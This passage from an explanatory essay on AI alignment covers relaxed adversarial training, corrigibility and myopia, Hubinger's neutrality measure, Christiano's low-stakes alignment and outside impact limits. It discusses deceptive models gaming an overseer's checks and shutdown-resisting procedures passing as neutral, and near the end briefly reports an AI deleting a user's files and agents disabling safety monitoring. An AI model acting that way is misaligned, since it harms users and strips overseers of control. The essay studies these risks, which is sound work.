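An earlier post of his, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, describes how such training could work. An adversary, which is a system that looks for the model's weaknesses, describes a situation in which the model might do something unacceptable. It doesn't have to construct the situation, so it can describe events that designers could never stage in training. The overseer, a human assisted by copies of the model, then estimates

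risk = probability that the situation arises after deployment × probability that the model behaves unacceptably in it

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot will encounter an unfamiliar fragile object, and the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that it would then break the object. The risk of breakage is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the overseer can see that the robot compares lost options, the 30% estimate might fall to 1%, and the risk to 0.001.

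The overseer starts out uncertain, so a model whose workings it can't read cannot get a low penalty just by behaving well. But the method works only if training can find a model that is capable, safe and readable enough for the overseer to see that it is safe. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition. The overseer's tools also have to withstand attempts to mislead them, because training rewards the model for convincing the overseer.

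### Why Hubinger expected more from corrigibility

Hubinger was sceptical of verifying low impact even with good tools. He thought it more promising to work out what corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, looks like inside a model.

One attraction of corrigibility is that a corrigible model might correct its own mistakes. Christiano argued that a model which respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to modify it, will want to become more corrigible. If its idea of those preferences is slightly wrong, it will try to correct it. A model with a slightly wrong idea of impact has no comparable reason to do so. In the comments, Wei Dai questioned whether short-term preferences are a good enough guide, because people may not notice that they are losing control, for example when an AI's argument changes their minds.

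Some forms of corrigibility might also be easier to recognise. Hubinger discusses myopia, in which a model considers only how best to answer the current question. A myopic model has no later goal to protect, so it would have no reason to become deceptively aligned.

Turner proposed checking for something closer to an impact measure. The overseer would verify that the model pursues its objective while penalising itself for becoming more able to achieve it, like the paperclip maker that declines to take over a steelworks. He thought this might remove the incentive for deception while limiting the model's abilities less than myopia would. It could also cover a case that AUP misses when used as a training penalty. A model that avoids modification will be more able to achieve its current goal later, and a penalty inside the model could include that gain if the model understands that it is in training.

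Hubinger replied that how much of a drawback myopia is depends on the training method. Under amplification, myopia helps, because a model that looks ahead might give a blank answer to make the human it imitates easier to predict next time.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubted both proposals. He argued that a system that looks only one second ahead would still consume the world's resources in half a second if this helped it in the next half-second. He also compared adding penalties to a goal with confining an AI, because both require designers to anticipate how something smarter than they are will approach an obstacle. Turner answered that nobody yet understood the causes of catastrophic incentives well enough to rule out a simple solution. Incentives to gain power kept returning in Turner's later work with AUP, which supports Demski's caution.

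### Measuring whether a search favours some goals

Hubinger did see a promising use for the mathematics of impact measures. *Relaxed adversarial training* suggests dividing a model into an objective, a model of the world, and an optimisation procedure that searches for ways to achieve the objective. Designers might build a network with a separate section for each, then check that the division held. People would have to examine the objective closely, but they would only have to verify that the other parts are value-neutral, meaning that they do not help some goals more than others.

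A procedure that is not neutral can cause problems even when it serves whatever goal people give it. Suppose an AI system is much better at raising a company's profits than at improving its customers' lives. If people use it for both, more of the available resources will tend to go toward profit, even though the system did what they asked each time.

Hubinger measures neutrality as

neutrality(f, Y) = standard deviation, over all goals y in Y, of [ V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) ]

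- Y is a set of goals.
- f is the optimisation procedure, and f(y) is the policy it produces when somebody gives it goal y.
- V_y(f(y)) is the total future value that this policy is expected to achieve by the standard of goal y, with later value discounted. The units must be comparable across goals.
- V_y(no-op) is the same quantity for a policy of doing nothing.

The standard deviation measures how widely the gains spread around their average. A perfectly neutral procedure scores 0, so a higher score means less neutrality.

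The table compares this with the average size of the changes, which is the quantity AUP uses before scaling.

| Gains for three goals | Average size of change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 5, 5, −5 | 5 | 4.7 |

In the second row, the gains differ from their mean by 5, 0 and −5. The squares of these differences average 50 ÷ 3, or about 16.7, and the square root is about 4.1. The third row shows why the sign of each gain matters. AUP ignores the sign, as did Hubinger's first version of the neutrality measure, so that version would have given this row a score of 0. Hubinger corrected the formula after Turner pointed out the problem.

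The two measures are less alike than Hubinger suggests in describing them as the first and second moments (the average and spread) of one distribution. AUP scores a single action by what the agent could achieve afterwards, while the neutrality measure is calculated from what the procedure actually achieves when given a different goal each time.

Neutrality also places no limit on impact. Gains of 100, 100 and 100 score 0, just like gains of 5, 5 and 5. A commenter noted that avoiding deactivation helps with almost every goal, so it adds little to the standard deviation. A procedure that resists being switched off could therefore pass as neutral, and people would have to rely on their separate check of the objective to prevent this.

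### Objections to the neutrality measure

Another commenter worried that a deceptive model might produce whatever output gives a good neutrality score, then behave differently when nobody is calculating one. Hubinger replied that the measure should apply to the algorithm inside the model, not to its output. But he conceded that a model that plans ahead could still cheat, so he wanted a guarantee of myopia as well. The neutrality check therefore depends on that guarantee, which is also an unsolved problem.

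The measure can also score a fair procedure as biased, because some goals, such as increasing the number of perpetual motion machines, are impossible for any optimiser. If a procedure gains 10 on each of three achievable goals and 0 on an impossible one, the standard deviation of its gains is about 4.3, slightly worse than in the 10, 5, 0 case. The commenter who raised this suggested that some kind of normalisation might help but did not know which kind.

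In 2020, Hubinger proposed measuring how strongly a procedure optimises for each goal by how unlikely a random action would be to do as well. If only one in a thousand random actions would serve a goal as well as the procedure does, the procedure has applied about 10 bits of optimisation to that goal, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. A neutral procedure applies about the same number of bits to every goal. This makes easy and difficult goals comparable, but the number is undefined for a goal like perpetual motion, where every action does equally badly.

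Shah's main objection was that he did not expect people to be able to separate a model's search cleanly from its objective. He was also unsure whether neutral optimisation makes sense apart from a particular environment. Another commenter suggested that a search procedure might be incomplete for goals other than the model's own. For example, the agent that learned to seek red things may have a search that tracks colours and little else. Hubinger accepted that procedures suit some goals better than others but thought the problem manageable. He argued that a procedure that predicts the results of each action and takes the best one need not strongly favour any goal.

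Hubinger listed other gaps himself. People would have to calculate a policy's value across situations that arise only after deployment, which they cannot sample in advance. They would also need a set Y of all the values they care about, which brings back much of the difficulty he had raised about outer alignment. As with Armstrong and Levinstein's list, though, they would not need to know how much each value matters.

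He called the formula a starting point and asked for experiments with reinforcement learning agents. Published tests of the formula are hard to find. *Latent Adversarial Training* builds on relaxed adversarial training, but it looks for situations in which a model behaves badly and does not use an impact or neutrality measure. Carlsmith has since taken up the wider worry in a talk, arguing that good values, such as preventing suffering, may be less competitive than values that favour growth and power for their own sake, even if people solve technical alignment. A neutral procedure would not remove this disadvantage, because the disadvantage comes from the goals themselves.

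### Limiting impact during training

A model might also need a limit on its impact only temporarily. Barnett proposed penalizing impact during training and testing. He expected larger experiments to require agents that understand more about the real world, so a model might become dangerous before its training was finished. He was pessimistic about the alternative of finding a way to align whatever goal a model happened to learn.

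He also imagined a penalty that fades as a system gathers evidence about what people value. The system might begin by doing laundry and washing dishes, and take on a task like running a company only after it understood human culture and philosophy. Such a penalty would suit a system that is uncertain about its objective and is therefore cautious.

Both plans put the penalty in the model's own objective, so designers would need to control that objective at the start of training, when they have the least reason to think they can.

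### Decisions with low stakes

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) describes conditions under which designers would not need that control. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than designers need to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize resources from people.

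Under these conditions, designers can train a model on the decisions that arise instead of trying to anticipate them. The robot that learned to avoid only vases would break about one laptop before retraining corrected it. The objection that training corrects a mistake only after it happens is much weaker here, because no single mistake does much damage.

Christiano states the goal as a limit on how much value the system loses compared with an aligned one:

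total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most harm one decision can do, k is the number of decisions made before training catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. If the constant and ρ are both 1 and k is 10, the limit after 10,000 decisions is 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 1 million decisions, it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. But if one decision could do 1 million units of harm, the limit after 1 million decisions would be 10 billion, which is too high to be reassuring.

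In this argument, a decision's value depends on what would follow if the system were aligned from then on. The total loss is then the sum of how much worse each decision is than the aligned choice, and retraining on those decisions reduces this sum. Researchers can prove a limit on this kind of sum for gradient descent when the loss function is convex (shaped like a single bowl). Neural networks do not have convex loss functions, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly as long as training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

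The designers also need a good objective, which is why Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to isolate something close to outer alignment. He warns that disaster is still possible if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, because the world could deteriorate in a thousand small steps. If each step destroyed 0.1% of what people value and the objective didn't capture the damage, only about 37% would remain after 1,000 steps. Retraining wouldn't correct this, because the system would be scoring well on its objective.

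Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) use the same distinction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They propose adversarial training for high-stakes settings, where good average performance is not enough because a single action can be catastrophic.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

An impact penalty could make a high-stakes setting low-stakes if it reliably kept the model from changing its environment much, since the model then couldn't do much lasting harm. If only the model's own behaviour enforces the limit, the model must already have learned to keep its impact low in every situation where a mistake would be irreversible. Designers would then be relying on inner alignment, which the low-stakes setting was meant to make unnecessary.

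Limits imposed from outside avoid this circularity. For example, Joey Kudish's backups made the deletion of his files reversible, regardless of what GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to do. But an outside limit still has to withstand the model it restrains, and OpenAI's agents disabled or removed safety monitoring.

*Relaxed adversarial training* uses a simple model to illustrate how the ability to recover from even one failure can greatly reduce the risk of lasting harm. Suppose a system fails at random with the same unknown probability at every step, and designers initially consider every value of that probability equally likely. After 1,000 training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next 10 steps is 10 ÷ 1,011, or about 1%. The chance of two or more is about 0.009%. If people can undo one failure but not two, the risk of lasting harm is more than a hundred times smaller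 than if they can undo none. The calculation assumes that steps after deployment resemble those in training, and a deceptive model would look for any difference between them.

An impact measure could itself serve as an outside limit. A separate program would predict the impact of each action the robot proposed and block any action above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it would stop the robot from breaking the vase (impact 4) or the laptop (impact 6), even if the robot had learned nothing about either. It would also forbid the omelette, and it would let the robot wake a sleeping child if the measure scored that as 0. The program could not rely on the robot's own predictions, because the robot might misreport them. It would also have to keep a running total, since 200 permitted actions with an impact of 0.1 each add up to 20.
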